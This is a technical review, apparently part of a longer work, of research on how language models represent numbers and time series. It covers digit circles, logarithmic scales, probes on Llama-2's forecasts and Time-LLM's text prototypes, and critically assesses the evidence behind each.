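$$h(a) = C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\ \text{ for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100\right],$$

where the fitted matrix C converts nine terms into a full hidden state. They call this shape a helix, because a point that circles while it also moves forward traces one. They fitted it to GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers below 100.

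Kantamneni and Tegmark used a stricter test than the earlier work to check whether the model uses the helix. They ran the model on a sum with a different first number, replaced that number's hidden state with the helix's reconstruction of the hidden state for the correct number, and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. At the best layer in GPT-J, it rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the actual hidden state. The rise was 6.83 with the waves but not the straight line, and only 3.09 with a polynomial and no waves, so the waves carry most of what the model uses for addition. On three other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5, the helix did worse than a generic nine-part summary of the hidden states, so it misses some of the information the model uses for those tasks.

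GPT-J's states also have a sharp break at 100. A load that climbs from 97 to 103 kilowatts would cross this break if the model read each value as one token.

Later work moved from sums to ordinary text. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) trained wave probes on numbers in medical notes, recipes and other texts, and tested them on numbers left out of training. The probes were more than 90% accurate in most cases, and the weakest results were mostly in the first and last layers. A probe trained on one middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B usually worked on the other middle layers too.

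They also report that all the models they compared share the same 63 strongest frequencies. They chose 63 because it was the size of the largest set on which every model agreed, so the perfect agreement partly results from that choice. The lack of such agreement for other vocabulary items is more telling.

The probes' failures are at least as informative for forecasting as their successes. Probes trained on artificial sums did not work on natural text, although probes trained on natural text did work on artificial sums. When a number spanned several tokens, probes could recover the preceding token from the last hidden state with 99% accuracy, but accuracy dropped quickly for tokens further back, and they could recover almost nothing of the fifth.

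### Logarithmic spacing

The remaining approach measures how far apart numbers lie in a model's hidden states. AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, projected hidden states onto the line along which they vary most, and compared the gaps between groups of numbers near successive powers of ten. Each gap would be ten times the previous one on an evenly spaced scale, a growth factor of 10, and equal to the previous one on a logarithmic scale, a growth factor of 1. They found growth factors of 0.83 for LLaMA-2-7B and 1.05 for Mistral-7B, but 0.54 for Pythia-2.8B and 1.33 for a small Llama 3.2 model.

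The Pythia figure is hard to interpret because, in a control from the same study, random strings of letters matched in length to the numbers gave a factor of 0.53 and almost as good an ordering. The spacing in Pythia may therefore reflect the length of the string instead of the size of the number.

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, works with distances directly and needs no projection. Cacioli placed 26 numbers between 1 and 1000 in five short sentences each, ran them through the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, and averaged each number's hidden states over the sentences. That gives 325 pairs of numbers. Two simple formulas then compete to predict the distance d between the hidden states of a pair:

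$$d \approx a + b\,|n_1-n_2| \qquad\text{or}\qquad d \approx a + b\,|\log n_1-\log n_2|.$$

The linear and logarithmic formulas give very different results for some pairs of numbers. The linear formula puts 500 and 1000 much further apart than 10 and 20, while the logarithmic formula gives both pairs the same distance because the numbers in each differ by a factor of two.

In Llama's best-fitting layers, the logarithmic formula had an R² (the share of the variation it explains) of 0.83 to 0.88, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for the linear one. It also fit better in all 16 upper layers of both models, for durations and lengths as well as plain numbers. Cacioli had registered this hypothesis before collecting the data. In Qwen-2.5-7B, added afterwards, the logarithmic formula again fit better than the linear one, but its R² was lower, reaching at most 0.54 outside the final layer.

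Larger numbers are also longer strings, which could produce part of this pattern. *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025) separates distance in size from edit distance, the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one string into another. For example, 99 and 100 are nearly equal but three edits apart, whereas 100 and 900 differ by one edit. Cacioli cites that paper for the finding that models mix the two kinds of distance. In Cacioli's data, logarithmic size accounted for 55–63% of the variation in distances and the number of digits for 8–15%. This suggests that string length doesn't explain most of the pattern, but the number of digits is a cruder control than edit distance.

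The choice of numbers also limits what the experiment could detect. Of the 17 numbers above 9, 16 end in 0 (the exception is 15). A wave with a period of 10 has the same phase at all 16, so it could hardly affect the distances between them. Cacioli planned to search for waves separately only if the other formulas fitted poorly. The logarithmic formula fitted well, so Cacioli never ran that search, but the good fit is not evidence against waves.

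### A probe with more inputs than examples

Cacioli also trained a linear probe to predict the logarithm of each number from its hidden state. The fit was perfect, with an R² of 1.0 at every layer. This is not evidence about how the model represents size, because a linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 coordinates can fit almost any set of values for only 26 numbers.

To see why in a smaller case, suppose hidden states had three coordinates and a probe was trained on two readings, 28 with the state (1, 0, 2) and 72 with the state (0, 1, 1). The targets are the base-2 logarithms of the readings, about 4.8 and 6.2. The weights (4.8, 6.2, 0) give both of these values exactly, and so do the weights (2.8, 5.2, 1). If the labels were swapped, the weights (6.2, 4.8, 0) would fit the wrong labels just as well. For a third reading with the state (1, 1, 0), the first set of weights predicts 11 and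 the second predicts 8. Weights that fit the first two readings perfectly could give any prediction for the third.

The same is true with 4,096 weights and 26 equations. If no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will match any 26 labels, even random ones. Cacioli's penalty on large weights selects one of these solutions but barely worsens the fit. Only testing on numbers kept out of training can show whether the probe has found something general, so the held-out results of Levy and Geva and of Kadlčík and colleagues are stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues used a related check, a control task in which the probe must predict a random number of the same length.

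Cacioli acknowledges this problem in the preprint and, instead of relying on the fit, shows that the main axis of variation among the 26 states correlates with logarithmic size at above 0.80. Size is therefore prominent in the states, but many other directions would have fitted the labels equally well, and the interventions used only the one the probe happened to find.

### Where the geometry is and where the model uses it

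Cacioli asked the models which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", is larger, and intervened by shifting their hidden states along the probe's direction. In layer 5 of Llama-3-8B, the shift changed the probability of the answer by 0.028 on average, 4.1 times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2.

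So the number scale was clearest in one layer, but moving along it had more effect in another. This is the preprint's most important result for anyone who reads hidden states to explain a forecast, but it needs several qualifications. The effect in layer 5 is small in absolute terms. The contrast is much weaker in Mistral, with ratios of 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one. The planned experiment failed because its questions were too easy for the models, so these figures come from an exploratory follow-up. The preprint also gives two different sizes for the effect in layer 23, 0.001 and 0.011.

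Late layers might still use size despite the weak effect there, but in a way that a shift along one straight direction doesn't reach, as Cacioli notes. A late shift at the numbers' own tokens may also have little effect because the model has already moved the relevant information to other tokens. Zhu and colleagues found that in Mistral-7B, changing the hidden states at the input numbers affected a sum mainly before layer 14, and that after layer 20 only the last token of the question mattered.

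Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, found a similar gap between what a probe can read and what a model answers. They asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions like "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" A linear probe trained on the hidden states picked the larger number in 93–99% of held-out cases, while the models answered correctly only 50–70% of the time. Llama-2-7B almost always named the second number, so it was right in 51% of cases, compared with 98% for its probe. The comparison isn't quite even, because the models' prompt contained a worked example and the probes' prompt did not, and Yuchi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B was imitating that example. Still, the model's answers did not reflect the correct ranking that was available in its hidden states.

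On artificial questions, Yuchi and colleagues' linear probe on Mistral-7B predicted the logarithm of a number with an R² above 0.998 and a median error of 2.3%. On numbers in scientific papers, the R² dropped to 0.51 and the median error rose to 19%. They suggest that numbers play many more roles in papers and that the model may represent these in different parts of the hidden state. Even on the artificial questions, a probe trained on ordinary decimals reached an R² of only 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation reached only 0.34 on decimals. A probe that seems to measure size in general may therefore depend on one sentence pattern and one way of writing numbers.

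Fine-tuning on such comparisons brought the two closer together. The models then answered 92% correctly on average, and 95% when they were also trained to produce hidden states that supported the classifier. Because fine-tuning changes the whole model, this result can't show that the original model used the direction the probe had found. Yuchi and colleagues acknowledge the same limit for probing in general.

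### Which findings are compatible

The logarithmic and "linear" findings agree. Zhu and colleagues used linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number throughout, and such probes should work if the model represents numbers on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli nevertheless presents the preprint as settling a conflict between Zhu and colleagues and AlQuabeh and colleagues.

A model can represent numbers with circles and waves alongside that scale, even though they rank pairs of numbers differently. The figures below assume a circle of radius 1 for each digit.

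| Pair | Difference in log₂ | Distance on the digit circles | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39 and 40 | 0.04 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 39 and 49 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 1 |
| 40 and 80 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1 |

The number 39 is much closer in size to 40 than to 49, but on the circles it is closer to 49, because only one digit changes. A hidden state with thousands of coordinates has room for a direction that tracks size and for several circles at right angles to it. A probe detects whichever of these its designer trained it to find. The distance between two whole hidden states combines them all, so the result depends on which numbers are compared. Comparing round numbers from 1 to 1000 makes the effect of size easier to see, while comparing consecutive numbers below 100 makes the effect of the circles easier to see.

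The linear component of Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix is harder to reconcile with a logarithmic scale. For numbers below 100, position along the main axis of variation in GPT-J's earliest hidden states changes almost linearly with the number, while a logarithm bends visibly over that range. But this result and the evidence for a logarithmic scale come from different models, layers and ranges of numbers, and any of these could account for the difference.

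A wider gap for explaining forecasts is that none of these experiments has a model continue a series. They all use a single number, a pair, or a short sum or sentence. The closest result to digit serialisation comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested long numbers that LLaMA-2 and Mistral process one digit at a time. At each digit, a probe can recover the value of the number so far. In a serialised series, the hidden state at the 2 of "4 2" might therefore contain 42, but that would be the scaled value, and the forecast might not depend on it. In the addition questions, a number's value could also be recovered at later words, but replacing the hidden states there had almost no effect on the answer.

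An intervention could test whether the model uses the digit circles to forecast the load that repeats 20, 35, 60, 45. Levy and Geva's reversal of the tens digit should turn a past 60 into a 10 in the model's representation. If the forecast for the matching hour then changed just as it does after editing the 60 to 10 in the text, that would be evidence that the model uses the circles in forecasting.

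These findings may not apply to the other two routes, because neither Time-LLM nor Chronos takes in the series as digits. Researchers would have to test separately whether those models represent numbers using circles, waves or a logarithmic scale.

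## Reading the coming forecast from hidden states

The studies of single numbers do not show what a model's hidden states contain while it continues a series. If Llama-2-7B continues the series 317, 327, 337 with 347, it writes 3, 4 and 7 in three separate runs through its layers and needs a fourth run to end the number. After the 3 and the 4, the forecast could still become 34, 34.7 or 3470. Piskorz and colleagues asked whether the hidden states at the last comma, before the model writes any of these digits, already contain the whole number.

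### A probe in two parts

They write each series as unscaled text, run Llama-2-7B over it once, and take the final token's hidden state from each of the last eight layers. Each state has 4,096 coordinates, so together they form a vector of 32,768. They train a probe to predict the model's forecast of the next value from this vector. As training targets, they use the mean and the median of 100 continuations that the model generates for each series. They also use the greedy forecast, which is the number the model writes when the most likely token is always chosen.

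An ordinary probe trained on squared error does badly when the numbers differ greatly in size. An error of 10% on a forecast of 5,000 adds 250,000 to the squared error, while an error of 10% on a forecast of 5 adds 0.25, so the small numbers hardly affect the training. The magnitude-factorised probe avoids this by splitting each number y into an order of magnitude m and a scaled value r:

$$m = \lfloor \log_{10}|y| \rfloor, \qquad r = \frac{y}{10^{m}}.$$

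The base-10 logarithm of 347 is about 2.54, which rounds down to an order of 2, and dividing 347 by 10² gives a scaled value of 3.47. The number 0.0347 has the same scaled value but an order of −2.

One part of the probe is a classifier that gives each possible order k a probability p_k. The other part estimates a scaled value r_k for each of these orders. Both are small networks with a single hidden layer of 512 units. Piskorz and colleagues train the classifier first, then freeze it and train the other part. The final estimate combines the three likeliest orders:

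$$\hat{y} = \sum_{k} p_k \, r_k \, 10^{k}.$$

Suppose the classifier gives order 2 a probability of 0.9 and order 1 a probability of 0.1, and the scaled value is 3.47 in both cases. The estimate is then 0.9 × 347 + 0.1 × 34.7, or about 316. The slight doubt about the order lowers the estimate by about 31, while a scaled value of 3.40 would lower it by only 7, to 340, if the order were certain.

Splitting the probe into two parts reduced errors by 33–42% compared with a plain network that had a hidden layer of the same size and was trained on the same hidden states. Piskorz and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure doesn't prove that the information is missing from the hidden states, because the probe may be the wrong kind.

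### How close the probe comes

The training data are synthetic sine waves, beats, pulses, random noise and a few similar shapes, in series of 3 to 40 values with varying amounts of noise. Piskorz and colleagues generated these series at four scales, the smallest between −1 and 1 and the largest between −10,000 and 10,000, and combined them into a set of about 66,000. On held-out series, the classifier identified the order of magnitude of Llama's forecast more than 90% of the time.

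That figure is hard to judge because Piskorz and colleagues do not report how often a rule that always predicts the last value's order of magnitude would be right. Such a rule might also do well, since the natural guess after 317, 327, 337 is another three-digit number.

They do report comparisons for the forecast itself, on the series between −1 and 1:

| How to predict Llama's mean forecast | MSE |
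|---|---|
| Average of the whole training set | 0.260 |
| Last value of the series | 0.087 |
| Average of the series | 0.035 |
| Probe on the hidden states | 0.006 |

The probe is far better than the simple rules. But predicting the average of each series removes 87% of the error left by predicting the training-set average, so the probe's task is mostly to find the general level of the series. An MSE of 0.006 also means a typical error of about 0.08. The model reads these series with four decimals, and such an error leaves even the first decimal uncertain, so the probe can get a good approximation of the coming number from the hidden states but not its digits.

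Piskorz and colleagues also compared the probe's estimate with the true next value of each series. The probe's MSE was 0.056, almost the same as that of the mean of Llama's 100 samples. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method that fits a smooth curve to the series, had an MSE of 0.072. The probe did about as well as the average of 20 to 25 samples, and it took 0.034 seconds, compared with 1.59 seconds for a single sample. This makes it useful as a fast substitute for sampling, but it does little to explain a forecast because it only produces roughly the same number.

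### Quantile probes

Llama's 100 continuations also show how uncertain its forecast is, and a second set of probes estimates that spread. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the samples falls. The median is the 50% quantile, for instance. Piskorz and colleagues train probes for seven quantiles between 2.5% and 97.5%, using a measure called the pinball loss. For a quantile level τ, an estimate q and a sample y, it is

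$$\max\big(\tau(y-q),\ (1-\tau)(q-y)\big).$$

Suppose the probe estimates the 95% quantile of the load at 70 kilowatts. A sample of 80 adds 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 to the loss, while a sample of 60 adds 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. Because a sample above the estimate adds nineteen times as much as one equally far below it, the total loss is lowest when about 19 out of 20 samples lie below the estimate.

On the synthetic data, the intervals between pairs of estimated quantiles had almost the right coverage. The 90% intervals contained 90.5–91.3% of Llama's samples, and the 50% intervals contained 48–53%. Coverage alone is weak evidence, because intervals that are too wide for some series and too narrow for others can still be right on average. Stronger evidence is that the estimated distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles rose and fell with the distance in the samples. The hidden states therefore contain information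 about how uncertain each forecast is.

The estimates were much less accurate for the outer quantiles. For the series between −1 and 1, the average error was 0.05 for the median but about 0.6 for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles. Only two or three of the 100 samples lie beyond each of these quantiles, so the training targets are noisy.

These results describe Llama's samples, not the actual future. If Llama is overconfident, a perfect quantile probe will be too, and the true load may fall outside the 90% interval far more than 10% of the time.

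### New lengths, real data and other models

A probe trained only on series of 10 to 20 values still gave reasonable intervals for shorter and longer series, though they were slightly worse than those from a probe trained on the full range of lengths. Real data were harder for the probes. Piskorz and colleagues collected about 45,000 sequences from 31 public datasets, including monthly airline passengers and daily births in the United States, and trained probes in three ways.

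| Training data for the probe | Samples inside the 90% interval, on real data |
|---|---|
| Other sequences from the same datasets | 88.5% |
| Other real datasets | 82.1% |
| Synthetic series only | 67.7% |

The top row is the easiest test. The split was random and many sequences are overlapping stretches of the same series, so a probe may be tested on nearly the same readings it was trained on. The synthetic experiments have the same weakness.

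The low figure in the bottom row may be due to the sizes of the numbers rather than a difference in how Llama represents real series. The forecasts for the real datasets range from thousandths to about 10¹³, while the synthetic training data stopped at 10,000. The probe had no class for numbers of 100,000 or more, so it would probably have failed on them whatever the hidden states contained. Piskorz and colleagues also suspect that the range of sizes is the main cause.

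The method worked about as well on four other models, with new probes trained for each. The MSE for the mean forecast was 0.007 for Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, 0.008 for Phi-3.5-mini and 0.009 for a Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Llama-2-7B remains the hardest case, because Llama 3 can write up to three digits as one token, so more of the number depends on the next token. All five models date from January 2025 or earlier.

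### Why a hidden state should contain predictive statistics

Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024), in *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, give a theoretical reason to expect results like these. A model that predicts the next item needs only those facts about the past that affect the prediction. They call a summary s of the past predictive sufficient if it gives the same prediction as the full past:

$$p(x_{n+1}\mid x_{1:n}) = p(x_{n+1}\mid s(x_{1:n})).$$

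In a simple model, the invented building is either open or closed each hour, and its average load is 60 kilowatts when open and 30 when closed. If the readings so far imply an 80% chance that it will be open next hour, the mean forecast is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 30 = 54 kilowatts. The forecast depends on past readings only through that 80%, so a network that kept the probability could discard the readings and forecast just as well.

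Zhang and colleagues work out three cases of this kind. If the values are independent draws from one distribution, the summary consists of quantities such as their mean and spread. If the values depend on a hidden condition that changes over time, such as whether the building is open or closed, the summary is the probability of each condition at the next step. If one of a fixed list of hypotheses produced all the data, the summary is the probability of each hypothesis.

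They then trained small three-layer networks on synthetic data of each kind and probed their hidden states, mostly with linear probes. With four hidden conditions, a probe identified the most likely next condition in about 91% of cases. They also probed for the most likely condition according to the best explanation of the entire sequence, which the network did not need for its prediction, and accuracy fell to about 60%. In the experiment with independent draws, the hidden state at the tenth value contained that value exactly but only a noisy trace of the nine before it, although a probe could recover their mean and spread.

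The theory applies less directly to Llama-2. In Zhang and colleagues' networks, every value is one token, so the hidden state has to support a prediction of the whole next value. In Llama-2, the token after the last comma of a serialised series is a single digit. Even a perfect model would need only enough information in that hidden state to predict that digit, because it runs again before each later digit and can attend to the entire series. The theory also doesn't establish whether the network has already combined its summary into a forecast, so a hidden state could contain the 80%, the 60 and the 30 but not the 54.

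### Whether the number is fixed before the first digit

Piskorz and colleagues go further and suggest that much of the model's "reasoning" about the number happens while it processes the input, and that writing the digits mainly outputs the result. The probe's success doesn't establish this, because the probe might do part of the forecasting. After 317, 327, 337, the hidden state may contain just the last value and the usual step of 10. A probe with 512 hidden units can easily learn to add them. It would then output 347 even if Llama did the addition only while writing the 4 and the 7.

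The hidden state at the last comma must contain some information about the next number, because the first token depends on it. But for series between −1 and 1, the first token can reveal little more than the sign, so the MSE of 0.006 requires information about later digits in some form.

One result is mild evidence against the idea that the model fixes its number before writing it. The probe was least accurate for the greedy forecast, with an MSE of 0.015, although this is the only target that the model writes as a number. If the model had fixed the number in advance, the greedy forecast should have been the easiest to read. Piskorz and colleagues attribute the result to the greedy forecast being a by-product of choosing digits one at a time. That is reasonable, but it means that the model determines at least part of the number while writing it. Greedy forecasts also jump when two digits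 are almost equally likely, which makes them harder for any probe to predict.

Three further tests would help, but the paper and its appendices don't report them. The most basic would train the same kind of probe on the raw readings to predict Llama's forecast. The published comparisons with the last value and the averages are much weaker tests, because those baselines can't be fitted to Llama's forecasts. The Gaussian process isn't a substitute either, because Piskorz and colleagues fitted it to each series and compared it only with the true next value. If a probe on the raw readings also reached 0.006, the hidden states would have offered no advantage.

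A random-weight control is also missing, and would show how much of the result depends on what Llama learned in training. The last missing test is an intervention, in which a researcher would change the hidden states at the last comma until the probe's estimate moves from 347 to 367. If the model then wrote 367, an effect on the first token could not explain the change, because both numbers start with 3. If it still wrote 347, it might be computing the later digits from the earlier readings.

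*What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?* (2026) includes such checks for Toto, a network that forecasts computer-monitoring data such as response times. It compares linear probes on Toto's hidden states with a probe on six summary statistics of the input and with four models trained on the raw readings. It also tests whether changing what the probe reads changes the forecast.

Piskorz and colleagues repeated the experiment using one layer at a time, from 16 to 32. Information about the mean forecast was most concentrated in layer 30, while information about uncertainty was spread more evenly. Combining layers worked better than using any single one. Llama doesn't necessarily use the same layers to write the number.

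Evidence from text gives no firmer support for long-range planning. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) trained two-layer probes on a small language model that had learned an artificial grammar with 32 tokens. The probes predicted the next token clearly better than chance, but not the tokens after it, and the paper calls the probing results inconclusive. The comparison with numbers is loose, because a grammar may allow many different continuations, while a rising series limits its next value to a narrow range.

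### Information that the model does not express

Piskorz and colleagues' probes predict forecasts that Llama-2 writes. Hidden states can also contain information that never appears in a model's answers, as Yuchi, Du and Eisner found when models failed to name the larger of two numbers. Schumacher, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Underestimates LLM Capability for Time Series Classification*, report a similar gap between hidden states and answers when models sort whole series into known classes. For example, the models have to tell desktop computers from laptops by a day of electricity use, or recognise whale calls in underwater recordings.

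They gave the digits and a plot of each series to three models that accept text and images, along with a multiple-choice question. They also trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the class from the final token's hidden state. The score is F1 averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of series assigned to a class that belong there with the share of the class's series that the method finds.

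| Model | Answer to the prompt | Probe, digits and plot | Probe, digits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.150 | 0.611 | 0.547 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 (24B) | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.579 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.242 | 0.672 | 0.633 |
| Llama with random weights | not tested | 0.583 | 0.572 |

All three models answered worse than uniform guessing, which scored 0.296. Two worked examples per class did not help, and asking for step-by-step reasoning helped only Llama. The probes scored far higher on the same prompts, so the hidden states contained information about the classes that was missing from the answers.

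However, the comparison gives the probes an advantage. They were trained on between 70 and almost 35,000 labelled series, depending on the dataset, while the prompted models were given at most a few examples. Supervised training therefore explains part of the gap between prompting and probing.

The bottom row shows how large that part may be. Schumacher and colleagues replaced Llama's weights with random ones and trained the same probes, which scored 0.583. A random network still turns each digit into a vector and mixes the vectors in a fixed way, so series with different digits produce different hidden states, which a linear probe can learn to separate. With digits and plot, the trained Llama scores only 0.028 higher than this control.

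With digits alone, the random network scored 0.572, higher than the trained Llama. The six scores listed for the separate datasets average 0.563 for Llama and 0.568 for Mistral, both just below the random network and slightly different from the published averages. Only Qwen is clearly ahead of the random network. With plots alone, the trained Llama scored 0.678 and the random network 0.172. Llama's training evidently helps it represent a plotted series, but these averages show no sign that the training makes the classes easier to read from digits.

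Schumacher and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one random network, built like Llama, so the comparison with Mistral and Qwen is indirect. They take their probe results as evidence of what the hidden states can support, not of what the models use. They also note that the probes may rely on simple properties such as the range of values, a steady trend or a regular cycle.

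## Mapping stretches of a series onto text prototypes

Reprogramming gives researchers a chance to put readable information into a model from the start, instead of probing its hidden states for information left by training. Time-LLM feeds each patch to Llama-7B as a combination of text prototypes built from word embeddings. If a prototype really matched the label "steady down", a large weight on it would describe the patch in words. The reliability of such a label depends on how the system forms its prototypes and what it is trained to do with them.

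### Time-LLM step by step

Time-LLM forecasts each series in a dataset separately. It first subtracts the series' mean and divides by its standard deviation, which are 50 and about 14.5 kilowatts for the invented building. The last patch, 72, 71, 65, 54, 43, 35, becomes 1.52, 1.45, 1.03, 0.28, −0.48, −1.03. As in Chronos, this removes the absolute level, so a label on a patch can describe its shape but not its level in kilowatts.

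A linear layer then turns each patch into a short vector. Jin and colleagues use 16 coordinates in their experiments on ETT.

The prototypes come from Llama's vocabulary. Jin and colleagues did not know in advance which words would suit a series, and they wanted far fewer vectors than the vocabulary contains. They let the system learn the selection. With the word embeddings stacked as the rows of a matrix E, the prototypes are the rows of

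$$E' = WE,$$

where W is a trained matrix with one row per prototype and one column per vocabulary token. There are 1,000 prototypes in the long-term forecasting experiments, except on one small dataset, and 100 in the short-term ones. Llama's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so for 1,000 prototypes W would have 32 million entries. That is more than the 6.6 million trained parameters Jin and colleagues report for the whole system, so their count apparently leaves W out or comes from a smaller version.

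An attention layer compares each patch with all the prototypes and replaces it with a mixture of them. Another linear layer then maps this mixture to 4,096 coordinates, the length of a Llama word embedding.

The written prompt in front of the patches includes the input's minimum, maximum and median, the direction of its trend, and the five time lags at which the series most resembles itself. To find the trend, the program adds up the differences between consecutive readings and writes "upward" if the sum is positive. The intermediate readings cancel out, so the sum is the last reading minus the first. For the building, this is 35 − 31 = 4, so the program would write "upward" even though demand has been falling since six in the evening.

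The frozen Llama processes the prompt and the patches together. The system discards the hidden states of the prompt, joins those of the patches into one vector, and converts this vector to the H forecast values with a final linear layer. It then reverses the normalisation. Training adjusts all the trainable layers, including W, to reduce the mean squared error of the forecasts.

### One patch worked through

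The attention layer uses the formula that also operates inside a language model, except that the queries come from the patches while the keys and values come from the prototypes. This arrangement is called cross-attention. With the patch vectors stacked as X, each head computes

$$Z = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V, \qquad Q = XW^Q,\quad K = E'W^K,\quad V = E'W^V.$$

The three W matrices on the right are trained. The paper divides the 16 coordinates of a patch vector among eight heads, so d = 2 for each head.

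Suppose there are three prototypes, and that in one head the building's last patch gets scores of 2, 1 and 0 after division by √d. The softmax raises e to each score, which gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divides each result by their sum, 11.11.

| Prototype | Score | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | (1, 1) |

The head's output is the weighted average of the value vectors:

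$$0.67\,(1,0) + 0.24\,(0,1) + 0.09\,(1,1) = (0.76,\ 0.33).$$

Eight heads together give 16 numbers, and everything Llama receives about the patch itself is computed from them. If someone had labelled prototype A "steady down", the weight of 0.67 would look like an explanation of how the system represents the patch.

Jin and colleagues write that combining prototypes represents a patch without leaving the space in which the language model was pretrained, but the formula doesn't guarantee this. The value matrix reduces each prototype to two coordinates per head, and the next linear layer can map the 16 resulting numbers to any region of the 4,096-dimensional space, including regions that contain no words.

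### Why a label may not fit its prototype

Each prototype is a mixture of the whole vocabulary, and to label it, someone has to pick a few nearby words, which may have had no part in the mixture. For example, suppose an invented vocabulary has the embeddings (1, 0) for "up", (0, 1) for "down" and (1, 1) for "river". A prototype made of half "up" and half "down" is (0.5, 0.5). It points in the same direction as "river", so a search for the word with the most similar direction would label it "river", which has a weight of zero. In Time-LLM, a prototype has a weight, possibly negative, for each of Llama's tokens, so a short label leaves out most of what went into it.

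The training objective is a more serious obstacle, because it depends only on the forecast errors. Nothing in it requires rising patches to use a prototype near words for rising. In fact, the same forecasts are possible with the labels shuffled. Take a trained system and put its prototypes in a different order, so that the vector once called "short up" is now where "steady down" used to be. Call the reordered matrix E″. As long as no prototype is a weighted sum of the others, there is a matrix M with E″M = E′, and therefore

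$$E''\,(MW^K) = E'\,W^K, \qquad E''\,(MW^V) = E'\,W^V.$$

Replacing the key and value matrices with these products leaves every key, value, weight and forecast unchanged, and therefore the MSE too, but falling patches now put their weight on the vector called "short up". The argument works for 1,000 prototypes because that many vectors with 4,096 coordinates can easily be linearly independent. It also works if E″ contains the embeddings of 1,000 unrelated words, again provided that none is a weighted sum of the others. A low error is therefore not evidence that training found sensible matches between patches and prototypes, although it may have.

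Even the weights may say less than they seem to. Add a fourth prototype, D, with the value vector (0, 0). These two sets of weights then lead to the same output:

| Prototype | Value vector | One set of weights | Another set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| D | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Output | | (0.76, 0.33) | (0.76, 0.33) |

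The weights must add up to one, so with n prototypes, n − 1 of them can vary freely. An output with d coordinates fixes at most d of these. In the example with three prototypes and two coordinates, the output allowed only one set of weights. When n − 1 is larger than d, other sets of weights give the same output. In Time-LLM's long-term experiments, n − 1 is 999 and d is 2. The query still determines one set of weights for each patch, so a plot of the weights correctly shows what the attention layer computed. But Llama receives only the output, so an explanation that depends on prototype B having a weight of 0.14 rather than 0.04 may rely on a difference that never reaches the language model.

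Jin and colleagues found that using more prototypes generally lowered the error on ETTh1, and they suggest that a small set adds noise to the mixtures. Designers who care mainly about accuracy will therefore prefer large sets, but these make the weights harder to interpret.

### The case study on ETTh1

Jin and colleagues base their case for interpretability on one example, in which the system maps 48 patches from ETTh1 onto 100 prototypes. They plot the weights as a grid, with a row for each patch and a column for each prototype, at several stages of training, starting from random values. In the trained system, only a few columns are active, and different patches use different combinations of them. They then pick ten prototypes at random and show how strongly these relate to several sets of words. They report high relevance for the two sets that describe properties of time series, and conclude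 that the prototypes learn to summarise "language cues".

The concentration on a few prototypes is useful because nobody could read an explanation with 100 terms. But it doesn't show what those prototypes mean, since a system with shuffled prototypes would produce an equally sparse grid.

The only evidence about what the prototypes mean is the word sets, which relate prototypes to words, not to the shapes of patches. Supporting a label such as "short up" would require showing that patches with a large weight on that prototype rise briefly, and do so more often than other patches. The paper's phrases "short up" and "steady down" come from an illustrative diagram, not from such a test. The text of the case study also doesn't compare the trained prototypes with untrained ones, which would show how much relevance to expect by chance. The case study uses 100 prototypes, while the settings for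 forecasting ETTh1 list 1,000.

When Jin and colleagues also removed the mapping onto prototypes, the MSE on ETTh1 rose from 0.362 to 0.410 for forecasts of 96 steps and from 0.398 to 0.412 for 192 steps. This suggests that the mapping helps forecasting, though not necessarily because of any link to language. It doesn't show whether the pretrained Llama contributes to the accuracy.

### Training series vectors to lie near words

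Other designers have added terms to the training objective that explicitly bring series and words together. *TEST* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that trains an encoder for stretches of a series before any forecasting. The encoder is trained contrastively to give similar vectors to two altered versions of the same stretch and different vectors to stretches that don't overlap. A frozen language model then receives these vectors, along with a few trained vectors that serve as its prompt.

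Sun and colleagues first thought of placing series vectors near the words "value", "shape" and "frequency", hoping that individual stretches would end up near words like "up" or "stable". In their classification tests, prototypes that better represented the language model's whole embedding space gave better results, and their main method instead uses the centres of clusters of word embeddings as prototypes. These prototypes serve as axes. The dot product of a series vector with each prototype gives one coordinate, and training makes these coordinates similar for similar stretches.

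Two details of this training make readable labels harder to get. The term that draws series vectors towards the prototypes sums their similarity to all the prototypes, so if "up" and "down" were both prototypes, it would pull a rising stretch towards each. Also, one of the two ways of altering a stretch cuts it into pieces and reorders them, and the encoder is trained to give the result a vector similar to the original's. The building's last patch could become 54, 43, 35, 72, 71, 65, which no longer falls steadily. If this training fully succeeded, the two versions would be hard to tell apart by their vectors.

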